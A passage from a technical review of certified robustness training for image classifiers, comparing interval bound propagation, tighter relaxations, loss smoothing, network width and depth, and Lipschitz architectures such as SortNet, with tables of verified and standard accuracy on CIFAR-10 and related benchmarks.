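|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

At 2/255, Wong–Kolter training also had about nine points more standard accuracy than IBP training (71.20% versus 62.02%). The looseness of IBP therefore reduces accuracy at this radius, and a tighter relaxation can avoid some of that loss without a special optimiser.

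Lee and colleagues attribute the change of order to the ramp-up of the radius during training. In a run that increased the radius to 8/255, the tighter methods started with lower losses than IBP (0.85 for Wong–Kolter and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP, against 1.64) but ended with lower verified accuracy. Their loss also varied more along the gradient direction, and their successive gradients were less similar. According to the paper, training with these methods settles early on weights that suit a small radius, and the uneven loss landscape keeps the weights from changing enough as the radius grows.

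The theory behind this compares the linear functions of the input that the relaxations use to bound the output. If a function's coefficients change quickly with the weights, the loss gradient can change quickly too, which makes gradient steps less reliable. In IBP these coefficients are always zero, so it avoids this source of instability.

The method in the last column of the table modifies CROWN-IBP to make it tighter and smoother. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for an unstable ReLU, and the method uses a single gradient step to choose slopes that tighten the bound. Most slopes end up at 0, which also makes the coefficients smoother. The method beats IBP and CROWN-IBP at every radius in the table, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness because the bounds are also tighter. Setting all the slopes to 0 gave a smooth loss but looser bounds and worse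 results, so smoothness alone was not enough.

Experiments that change the bounds during training give further evidence that the best choice depends on the radius. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP and reported better results than IBP for every weighting of the clean loss that it tried. The usual CROWN-IBP training method starts with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually replaces them with IBP bounds. Lee and colleagues compared this with keeping CROWN-IBP bounds throughout. Moving to IBP raised verified accuracy at 8/255 from 26.66% to 33.06%, but lowered it at 2/255 from 53.78% to 47.74%. The 33.06% figure comes from earlier literature, so the comparison at 8/255 is less controlled. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain at 8/255 to IBP's smoother loss, whereas the schedule's inventors had attributed it to a good starting point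 for IBP training.

### Gaussian loss smoothing

If tight bounds fail because their loss is hard to minimise, smoothing that loss should help. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss L at the weights θ with its average over small random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ξ)], where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

"Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations" proves that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, under a mild condition on how fast the original loss L grows, and that its local minima are less sharp than those of L. The noise level σ has to suit the network. On an adversarially trained CNN3, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a poor local minimum in the CROWN loss, 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 · 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

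The exact average is intractable, so two methods are used to estimate its gradient. PGPE (Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration) does not need gradients of the bounds. At each step it draws 128 random directions, computes the loss a short distance forwards and backwards along each, and moves the weights towards lower loss. RGS (Randomized Gradient Smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

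PGPE and RGS can move a weight in opposite directions, as the one-weight network ReLU(x + w) + 1 shows. At w = 0 with σ = 0.1, the slope of CROWN's smoothed lower bound is about −3.5, because the average includes the jump. PGPE estimates this slope, so it would correctly lower w. The ordinary slope is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so RGS gets 0.5 on average and would raise w. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. So if RGS helps, the reason cannot simply be that it smooths out the jumps.

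With PGPE, CROWN training beat IBP training in all four settings on CNN3, which has only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent under branch-and-bound.

| Benchmark | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
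| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

The order changes partly because PGPE makes IBP training worse by three to four points. CROWN with PGPE beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. At 8/255 it is worse than ordinary CROWN training. PGPE started from adversarially trained weights, while ordinary training started from an initialisation designed for IBP, so the optimiser was not the only difference.

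The largest improvement was on an even smaller network with 1,100 weights, at radius 0.1 on MNIST, where PGPE raised the verified accuracy of CROWN training from 68.47% to 85.00%. Ordinary IBP training reached 82.46%.

### Larger networks

RGS made it possible to train CNN5, a network with three convolutional layers, and a wider version called CNN5-L. Balauca and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP, an expressive loss, separately for these networks, so the comparison is reasonably fair. All the results below are for CIFAR-10.

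| Radius | Network (weights) | Training | Standard (%) | Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN5 (281,000) | IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| 2/255 | CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| 2/255 | CNN5 | CROWN | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| 2/255 | CNN5 | CROWN with RGS | 67.88 | 54.91 |
| 2/255 | CNN5-L (1.25 million) | MTL-IBP | 70.60 | 56.36 |
| 2/255 | CNN5-L | CROWN with RGS | 72.64 | 59.34 |
| 8/255 | CNN5 | IBP | 41.05 | 29.12 |
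| 8/255 | CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 44.53 | 29.62 |
| 8/255 | CNN5 | CROWN with RGS | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| 8/255 | CNN5 | CROWN with RGS, starting from the IBP network | 41.66 | 29.25 |

At 2/255, CROWN training alone beats IBP on CNN5 by 7.8 points of verified accuracy, and RGS adds only 1.8 more, so most of the gain comes from the tighter bounds. MTL-IBP gains almost as much over IBP while keeping the loose bounds, so tighter bounds and expressive losses seem to recover much of the same accuracy. On CNN5-L, CROWN with RGS is three points ahead of MTL-IBP in verified accuracy, which suggests that loose bounds still reduce accuracy somewhat under an expressive loss. CROWN with RGS was also ahead on TinyImageNet with CNN5, at 19.73% against 18.07%.

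At 8/255, CROWN with RGS does worse than IBP unless it starts from the IBP-trained network. Balauca and colleagues suggest that CROWN does not regularise strongly enough to make proofs possible at large radii. But the CROWN network trained from scratch was also less robust, with an adversarial accuracy of 25.93% compared with 29.14% for the IBP network. Missing proofs can explain at most 0.7 points of the deficit.

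### Optimisation or representation

The comparison between CROWN training with and without RGS is the cleanest test of whether optimisation limits accuracy, because both runs use CNN5, the same bounds and the same training settings. With RGS, standard accuracy is 2.5 points higher and verified accuracy 1.8 points higher at 2/255. This part of the gap therefore comes from the training process, not from a limit on what CNN5 can represent.

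RGS did not necessarily find a network with a lower CROWN loss. Noise in the weights favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and such networks may generalise better even if their training loss is no lower. Comparing the two networks' unsmoothed CROWN losses on the training images would help to distinguish better minimisation from better generalisation.

The starting point matters more than RGS in these experiments. At 8/255, starting CROWN training from the IBP network raised verified accuracy by four points, with the same architecture, bounds and optimiser. This again shows that CNN5 can represent a better network than training found. The result was still no better than MTL-IBP, so there is no evidence that tighter bounds would recover the accuracy lost at this radius. A better optimiser might change this, because current training may not reach the networks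 on which tighter bounds would help. Even then, the bounds would still be somewhat loose, since relaxations of single neurons cannot bound every function exactly.

Computation limits how far anyone can test this. Training CNN3 on CIFAR-10 with PGPE took about 840 GPU-hours (5.6 per epoch for 150 epochs). RGS took about 350 GPU-hours for CNN5, while MTL-IBP needed just over three hours on one GPU of the same type. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with CROWN bounds, mainly because the bounds require too much computation.

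It is unclear whether anyone has since scaled the method to CNN7, and some later work still uses interval bounds. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), which trains a network together with compressed versions of itself, could in principle use tighter relaxations but uses SABR's small boxes. De Palma's 2026 paper on robust teachers cites Gaussian loss smoothing but trains CNN7 with CC-IBP.

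Existing results for smaller networks cannot replace such a test, because network size also has a large effect. At 2/255, CNN5-L trained with CROWN and RGS beats CNN7 trained with IBP by about five points of standard accuracy and three of verified accuracy. But CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP beats this CNN5-L network by about six points of standard accuracy, even though MTL-IBP uses looser bounds.

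## Experiments that vary the network

Nearly all the comparisons so far used CNN7 or smaller ReLU networks. Using a different network changes the set of classifiers available to training, but it also affects how tight the interval bounds are and how easily gradient descent makes progress.

### Propagation tightness

When an image is perturbed within a given radius, a network's possible outputs form a region, and the smallest box around that region is the best result any interval method could give. IBP usually gives a larger box because it replaces the set of possible values with a box after every layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) defines a network's propagation tightness τ, for each output, as the width of the smallest box divided by the width of IBP's box. IBP is exact when τ = 1 and almost useless when τ is near 0.

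Both widths have simple formulas for a linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation functions. With ε as the vector of input radii, the output radii are

smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε
IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The smallest box is found by multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. For example, suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. If each input can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and the output a radius of 4ε, so τ = 2ε/4ε = 1/2.

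Computing the smallest box is intractable for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues use a local version. They remove the ReLUs that are inactive at a given image, treat the rest as a linear network, and calculate τ for an infinitesimal box. This ignores ReLUs that switch on or off within the perturbation region. On a small three-layer MNIST network, the local value was within 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05, and within about 2.2% at 0.1.

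Tightness τ measures the quality of the bounds, not robustness. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the output far more sensitive to the input but leaves τ unchanged.

In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact for every box only if all the paths from any one input to any one output contribute with the same sign. The example violates this condition because x₂ reaches the output with weight +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. When this condition holds and no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix W₂W₁ determine all its other signs, so with ten inputs and ten outputs only 19 of the 100 signs are free. Mao and colleagues regard this restriction as strong regularisation that explains the accuracy lost in IBP training.

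However, the restriction disappears if weights can be zero. The outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have a sign pattern that the rule forbids for a network without zero weights. A network can compute both with exact bounds if it has one hidden neuron for each output and connects each neuron only to that output. Additional neurons can therefore make IBP tight without limiting what the network computes, which is one reason to expect wide networks to do better.

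### What width, depth and training do to tightness

Before training, wide layers make the bounds looser. If a layer adds up n random terms, they partly cancel, and the sum grows in proportion to √n. IBP adds their absolute values, which grow in proportion to n. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues derive

τ = √π · Γ((n+1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

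where τ is now the ratio of the average widths and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056. Depth has a stronger effect, because for L layers τ is at most the value for the narrowest layer raised to the power L/2, rounded down. Six layers of width 500 therefore start below 0.0002. The scale of the initial weights makes no difference to τ.

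Training with IBP reverses this. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step to reduce the part of the IBP loss caused by the perturbation does not reduce τ. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that τ is the same for every pair of input and output. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network, the effect was large:

| Training | τ at 2/255 | Standard / verified at 2/255 (%) | τ at 8/255 | Standard / verified at 8/255 (%) |
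|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.)

Tightness (τ) is mostly a property of the trained weights, since one architecture can have values from 0.001 to 0.8 at the same radius. Standard accuracy falls as τ rises. At a radius of 2/255, the highest verified accuracy comes with a τ of only 0.033, because branch-and-bound compensates for loose bounds. At 8/255, the best two networks have nearly exact bounds.

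For SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box that IBP propagates, and only slightly on the full perturbation radius.

### Wider ReLU networks

Narrow layers can make bounds loose after training, whatever the weights. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that compresses d inputs into k values and then reconstructs them. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can reconstruct every point exactly. But a box around a point extends in all d directions, and the reconstruction spreads it out. When the k directions are random and d is large, IBP's box grows by a factor of about 2k/π, and even the smallest box that contains the outputs grows by about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. If k = d, the network can copy its inputs, and the box does not grow.

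The result applies to randomly oriented data in a linear network, so it only suggests that width should help certified training. Mao and colleagues tested this by training CNN7 at several widths and verifying it with branch-and-bound.

| Benchmark | Training | Width | Standard, before → after (%) | Verified, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1× → 4× | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
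| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 1× → 4× | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 1× → 2× | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
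| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

Certified accuracy fell slightly for IBP at 8/255 when Mao and colleagues widened the network, although they write that width improved it in all settings. Most of the gains elsewhere are below half a percentage point, about the variation that Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds. Most of the changes are increases, so width probably helps a little, but a network twice as wide as CNN7 recovers very little of the lost accuracy.

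Width matters much more when the network is small. Mao and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised standard accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and verified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though the bounds became slightly looser (τ fell from 0.871 to 0.803). Widening CNN7 further seems to bring little of this benefit.

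On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could verify kept rising as CNN7 was widened from half to sixteen times its standard width, but by less each time. Some of the difficulty at the standard width is therefore in fitting the training set, not only in generalising from it. We cannot tell from this result whether the narrower networks are unable to represent a better solution or the wider ones are merely easier to train.

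Wider networks may not help in the same way without interval bounds. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that widening adversarially trained networks improved natural accuracy but made predictions less stable under perturbation.

### Deeper ReLU networks

When depth varies, training is a more likely cause of changes in tightness. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could verify peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which they interpret as a sign of stronger regularisation. Since random weights give exponentially looser bounds in deeper networks, training has to tighten them more.

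A deeper network can nevertheless copy a shallower one exactly, because an extra layer that passes each non-negative value through with a weight of 1 changes neither the outputs nor the interval bounds. If the extra layers preserve the image size and the number of channels, the lowest possible IBP loss of a 13-layer network on the training set is no higher than that of the seven-layer network, apart from any penalty on the weights. The drop beyond seven layers therefore probably means that training failed to find networks that the architecture can represent. This inference is not conclusive, because a lower loss does not always mean that a larger share of images is verified.

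The experiment used only IBP training, so it does not show that seven layers are best for expressive losses. Those losses put much less weight on the interval bounds at 2/255 and might work with deeper networks.

### Batch normalisation and initialisation

Changes that only help training can have a larger effect than doubling the width. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the bounds in IBP training explode at the start and that training then makes too many ReLUs permanently inactive.

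The first problem comes from initial weights chosen for ordinary training. For a layer with n inputs per neuron and symmetric random weights, Shi and colleagues show that the average width of the intervals grows by a factor of

(n/2) · E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. The common Xavier initialisation gives a factor of √n/4, which is 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. They draw the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n instead, which makes the factor exactly 1. This keeps the absolute width of IBP's intervals stable but does not change τ, because it shrinks the true output ranges along with the bounds.

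Reducing the IBP loss pushes ReLUs towards inactivity, because a ReLU that always outputs 0 has exact bounds. Too many inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity and block gradients. Batch normalisation counters this by moving the centres of the intervals back towards zero. Shi and colleagues also penalise widening intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs during ramp-up. Both penalties gradually decrease to zero by the time the radius reaches its target.

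The table shows the effect on CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs, with IBP as the verifier. The figures are averages over five runs, converted from error rates.

| Training setup | Standard (%) | Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79 | 30.79 |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
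| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| The same, with both penalties but the old initialisation | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| The same, with the new initialisation and both penalties | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Adding batch normalisation after a single fully connected layer raised verified accuracy by 2.2 points. The new initialisation did not help on its own, possibly because it makes the outputs vary too little early in training, but it helped when combined with the penalties.

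Adding batch normalisation does not let the network represent anything new. After training, it multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another, and one can merge both constants into the preceding layer without changing the outputs or the IBP bounds. The initialisation and the fading penalties do not change the set of possible networks or the final loss either. The whole gain of 5.4 points of standard accuracy and 3.9 points of verified accuracy therefore comes from training reaching a different network. This gain is larger than the differences between the expressive losses on CNN7 at this radius.

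### Residual networks

Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, had no accuracy advantage in certified training, although they are among the most accurate networks under ordinary and adversarial training. Shi and colleagues trained CNN7, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt (another residual design) with three IBP-based procedures, all with the same 160-epoch schedule and batch normalisation. Each cell gives standard and IBP-verified accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

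| Training | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 41.24 / 30.33 | 39.61 / 29.93 | 38.92 / 28.74 |
| Plain IBP | 46.20 / 32.99 | 45.69 / 32.55 | 44.77 / 31.72 |
| IBP with the improvements above | 48.28 / 34.42 | 48.05 / 34.09 | 46.32 / 33.09 |

The procedures rank in the same order on all three networks, and the ranking of the networks does not depend on the procedure either. The choice of procedure changes verified accuracy by about four points, and the choice of network by less than two. However, all three procedures end with the same IBP loss, so the table compares ways of reaching a solution more than it compares losses. CROWN-IBP also usually needs a longer schedule than this to do well.

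The plain network's lead also does not show that residual networks are unsuitable for certification. The schedule and other settings were developed mostly with feedforward networks, and the initialisation needs adjusting for skip connections. IBP was the only verifier, so the comparison does not measure any advantage a residual network might have under branch-and-bound.

### Five networks, each with its own tuning

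Kaulen and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They ran their search for whole Pareto fronts on four more networks, separately for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, so each combination of network and method had its own tuned settings, including the learning rate, training radius and schedule.

The narrow CNN7 has half as many filters as the standard one, and the wide CNN7 has twice as many. CNN9 has two more layers than the standard CNN7, and CNN5 has two fewer. This CNN5 is much larger than the network of the same name in the experiments with Gaussian loss smoothing. Going by the layer sizes, CNN5 has about 4 million weights, the narrow CNN7 8 million, the standard one 17 million and the wide one 35 million.

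The wide CNN7 gave very strong trade-offs with every method, as the results on width would suggest. But smaller networks also reached the joint fronts over all five architectures:

- For SABR, more than half of the front consisted of standard CNN7 networks, mostly where verified accuracy was high.
- For MTL-IBP, the front included three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5.
- For CROWN-IBP, it included one CNN5.
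- For IBP, one standard CNN7 appeared among the wide ones.

A network with a quarter of CNN7's weights can therefore match the larger ones at some trade-offs. If the number of weights were the main limit on accuracy at this radius, the largest network should be ahead at every trade-off. But the search trains each configuration only once, so a single CNN5 on a front could also be a lucky run.

Differences in the verification limits make the comparison less certain. The four additional networks had 300 seconds per image, while CNN7 had 1,000 in the main experiments. Kaulen and colleagues note that a short limit may favour small networks, because each branch-and-bound step takes less time for them. The verifier also processed 1,024 subproblems at once for CNN5 and both smaller versions of CNN7, but only 512 for the wide CNN7 and CNN9. If the standard CNN7 kept its longer limit in this comparison,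 it had an advantage over all the others.

### Networks that are robust by construction

ReLU networks become provably robust only if training makes them so. Another approach limits how quickly any network of a given design can respond to its input. A function f is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input value by at most ε changes f by at most ε. If this holds for every logit, a perturbation can lower the correct logit by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so no margin falls by more than 2ε. The prediction is therefore certain to be robust whenever

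f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 2ε for every wrong class i.

At ε = 8/255, a margin above about 0.063 is enough to verify robustness. Checking the margin takes one ordinary run of the network, without interval bounds or branch-and-bound.

A ReLU network is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 1, but this design is poor for ℓ∞ robustness. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves impossibility results for such networks using Boolean functions, such as "or", whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

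Take d inputs. Give the label −1 to the point 0, where all inputs are 0, and +1 to each point eⱼ, where only input j is 1. The ideal classifier checks whether the largest input is above 1/2, and it withstands any change below 1/2. Now let g be the output of a 1-Lipschitz ReLU network whose sign is the prediction, so that |g(x)| is the certified radius at x. For every neuron in the network, the changes caused by switching on each input separately satisfy

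Σⱼ |g(eⱼ) − g(0)| ≤ 1.

This holds in the first layer because the sum there is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. A ReLU never enlarges a change. Each neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of neurons that satisfy the inequality, and its absolute weights again add up to at most 1, so it satisfies the inequality too.

At least one of the d changes is therefore at most 1/d. To certify radius ε at both 0 and the corresponding eⱼ, the output has to rise by at least 2ε between them, so ε can be at most 1/(2d). With two inputs, the limit is 1/4, half the largest possible radius. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.00016, however deep the network is.

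The limit applies to the certificate, not to the network's actual robustness. For example, with two inputs of at least −1, the network

⅓ · [ 2 · ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) ] − ½

satisfies the weight limit and equals max(x₁, x₂)/3 − 1/6. It withstands any change below 1/2 at all three points, but its output there is only ±1/6, so the Lipschitz certificate proves a radius of just 1/6.

### ℓ∞-distance neurons and SortNet

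The proof for ReLU networks works because each activation depends on only one weighted sum. An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids the limit by taking a maximum over all its inputs:

u(x) = maxⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored point w, plus a bias b. By the triangle inequality, the neuron is 1-Lipschitz for any w, and so is any network built from such neurons. With w = 0 and b = −1/2, a single neuron solves the "or" problem with the best possible radius.

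*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* reports that two layers are enough to represent any Boolean function. In one construction, the first layer has a neuron for each point labeled +1, which computes the input's distance to that point. On Boolean inputs, this distance is 0 at the point and 1 everywhere else. A second-layer neuron with all its stored values set to 1 and b = −1/2 then outputs +1/2 if any distance is 0, and −1/2 otherwise.

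A similar network can fit real images by storing all the training images in its first layer. For each class, a second-layer neuron computes minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. In CIFAR-10, training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, so every training image has a margin of at least 0.212 and a certified radius of at least 0.106, or 27/255. The network stores about 154 million values, nine times the number of weights in CNN7. Like the bump network, it is only a lookup table for the training images.

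The architecture of ℓ∞-distance networks provides a certificate, but the networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output and receives a gradient. The original training method therefore starts with an ℓ_p norm, which depends on all the differences, and gradually raises p until the norm becomes the maximum. According to Shi and colleagues, this took 800 epochs and gave 51.68% standard and 35.10% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When they shortened the schedule to 160 epochs, verified accuracy fell to 31.56%, while CNN7 with their IBP training averaged 34.42%.

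The 2022 paper *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* introduces SortNet, which generalises ℓ∞-distance neurons. A SortNet neuron sorts the absolute differences between its inputs and a stored point, then takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the neuron 1-Lipschitz. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron, while spreading the weight lets other inputs affect the output. GroupSort networks, which sort small groups of neurons between ordinary linear layers, are also a special case of SortNet. According to the paper, shallow GroupSort networks cannot represent every Boolean function exactly, and training SortNet takes about as much computation as training a standard network.

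The table compares the published SortNet results, as De Palma and colleagues list them, with those of two CNN7 networks from the Pareto search. Each cell gives standard and verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Network and training | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| CNN7, IBP | 71.40 / 55.54 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CNN7, MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

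At 8/255, SortNet leads the ReLU networks by five points in verified accuracy without losing standard accuracy, so the ReLU networks are well below what is possible at this radius. At 2/255, SortNet is close to IBP-trained CNN7, and MTL-IBP is ahead by 12 points in standard accuracy and almost 8 in verified accuracy.

The results may differ between the two radii because the networks are certified differently. SortNet's published results use margins alone, without branch-and-bound, which raises CNN7's verified accuracy mainly at 2/255. At 8/255, CNN7 needs nearly exact interval bounds, which SortNet's design does not require.

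SortNet's lead at 8/255 cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because SortNet also has its own training loss and a different certificate. The plain ℓ∞-distance network is also robust by construction, but its verified accuracy of about 35% was no better than that of CNN7. Some of SortNet's advantage could come from its more general neurons and some from its training.

### When the loss decides between 1-Lipschitz functions

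In 1-Lipschitz networks, the loss can control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness without changes to the architecture or the certificate. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that the loss settings determine this trade-off, and that these networks have an undeserved reputation for low accuracy.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint does not by itself rule out any decision boundary that an ordinary network can produce. Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of g, and g changes by at most L times the change in its input. Dividing g by L makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction the same, but it also shrinks the output and therefore the certified radius.

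The scale of the output then matters to the loss. Write z = y · f(x) for the margin, where y is +1 or −1, and consider the cross-entropy with a scale s:

L_s = log(1 + e^(−sz))

In an unconstrained network, s has little effect on which classifiers can reach a low loss, because the network can multiply its last weights by any number. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot rescale its weights freely, so the choice of s matters more. For small s, the loss is approximately log 2 − sz/2, so training maximises the average margin and may misclassify a few difficult points to enlarge the margins of easy ones. For large s, the loss divided by s approaches max(0, −z), which penalises only misclassified points.

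Six points on a line can show the effect. The points −4, −3 and 1 have label −1, and −1, 3 and 4 have label +1. The function f(x) = x has an average margin of 2 but misclassifies the points at −1 and 1. A zigzag function with slopes of ±1 that crosses zero at −2, 0 and 2 classifies all six correctly, with an average margin of 1.33.

| Function | Loss at s = 0.1 | Loss at s = 1 | Correct | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 2.5 |
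|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.604 | 0.460 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Zigzag | 0.629 | 0.251 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The loss is lower for the straight line at s = 0.1 and for the zigzag at s = 1. At a radius of 2.5, choosing between them means trading accuracy against robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the zigzag is better on both measures, so a loss with s = 0.1 would reduce accuracy without improving certified robustness.

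The CIFAR-10 training set resembles the second case, because its classes are much further apart than the benchmark radii require. A poorly chosen loss could therefore create a trade-off on the training images even though neither the data nor the function class requires one. The example leaves out generalisation and the difficulty of training, and *Pay attention to your loss* acknowledges the omission of training difficulty as a limitation. Its toy experiments are also single runs, so they do not show how much the results vary by chance.

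The scale s is only partly comparable to the α of expressive losses. Changing s changes how strongly the loss rewards large margins, while changing α changes the weight on the interval bounds relative to an attack. Both are single numbers that affect which network training produces, among those the same architecture can represent.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

Measuring how much accuracy depends on the loss and how much on the network would require training every network with every loss. The networks could include CNN5, the standard and wide CNN7, a residual network and SortNet. The losses could include the mix of clean and IBP loss, SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP.

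Expressive losses can also be defined for a 1-Lipschitz network. Its guaranteed lower bound on each margin is zᵢ(x) − 2ε, which can take the place of the IBP bound in CC-IBP or MTL-IBP. The mixed margin of CC-IBP becomes

(1 − α) · zᵢ(x_adv) + α · (zᵢ(x) − 2ε).

This satisfies all three conditions of the definition as long as the attack stays inside the perturbation region. Conversely, one could train CNN7 with SortNet's loss, applied to the IBP bounds. These two additions would show whether SortNet's lead at 8/255 comes from its architecture or its loss.

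Each pair of loss and network would need the same number of search trials, a search range wide enough to include its best settings, and several random seeds for the final networks. Tuning on held-out training images would keep pairs with many settings from gaining an advantage on the test set. Initialisation and batch normalisation would have to suit each network, since Shi and colleagues gained almost four points from such changes without altering the final loss.

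Verification effort is harder to equalise across networks. The same time limit per image favours small networks, and Lipschitz networks can be certified without using that time. Reporting both verified accuracy at several time limits and adversarial accuracy under one strong attack would show whether a network is less robust or only harder to verify.

If one network had a better Pareto front than another under every loss, that difference would be due to the network. If the ranking of the losses changed between networks, the effect of the loss on accuracy would depend on the network, and a ranking obtained on CNN7 would not carry over to other architectures.

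Computing every loss for every trained network on the training images would also help to identify failures of training. If a CNN7 network trained with SABR had a lower MTL-IBP loss than the one trained with MTL-IBP at the same α, then training with MTL-IBP would have missed a better solution. One could then no longer attribute the MTL-IBP network's accuracy to the loss alone.

The main obstacle is computation. For five ReLU networks and four methods at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed about 4,800 hours on one GPU for the searches and another 8,700 hours for verification. That covered only one radius and one dataset, with tuning on the test images and one training run per configuration.
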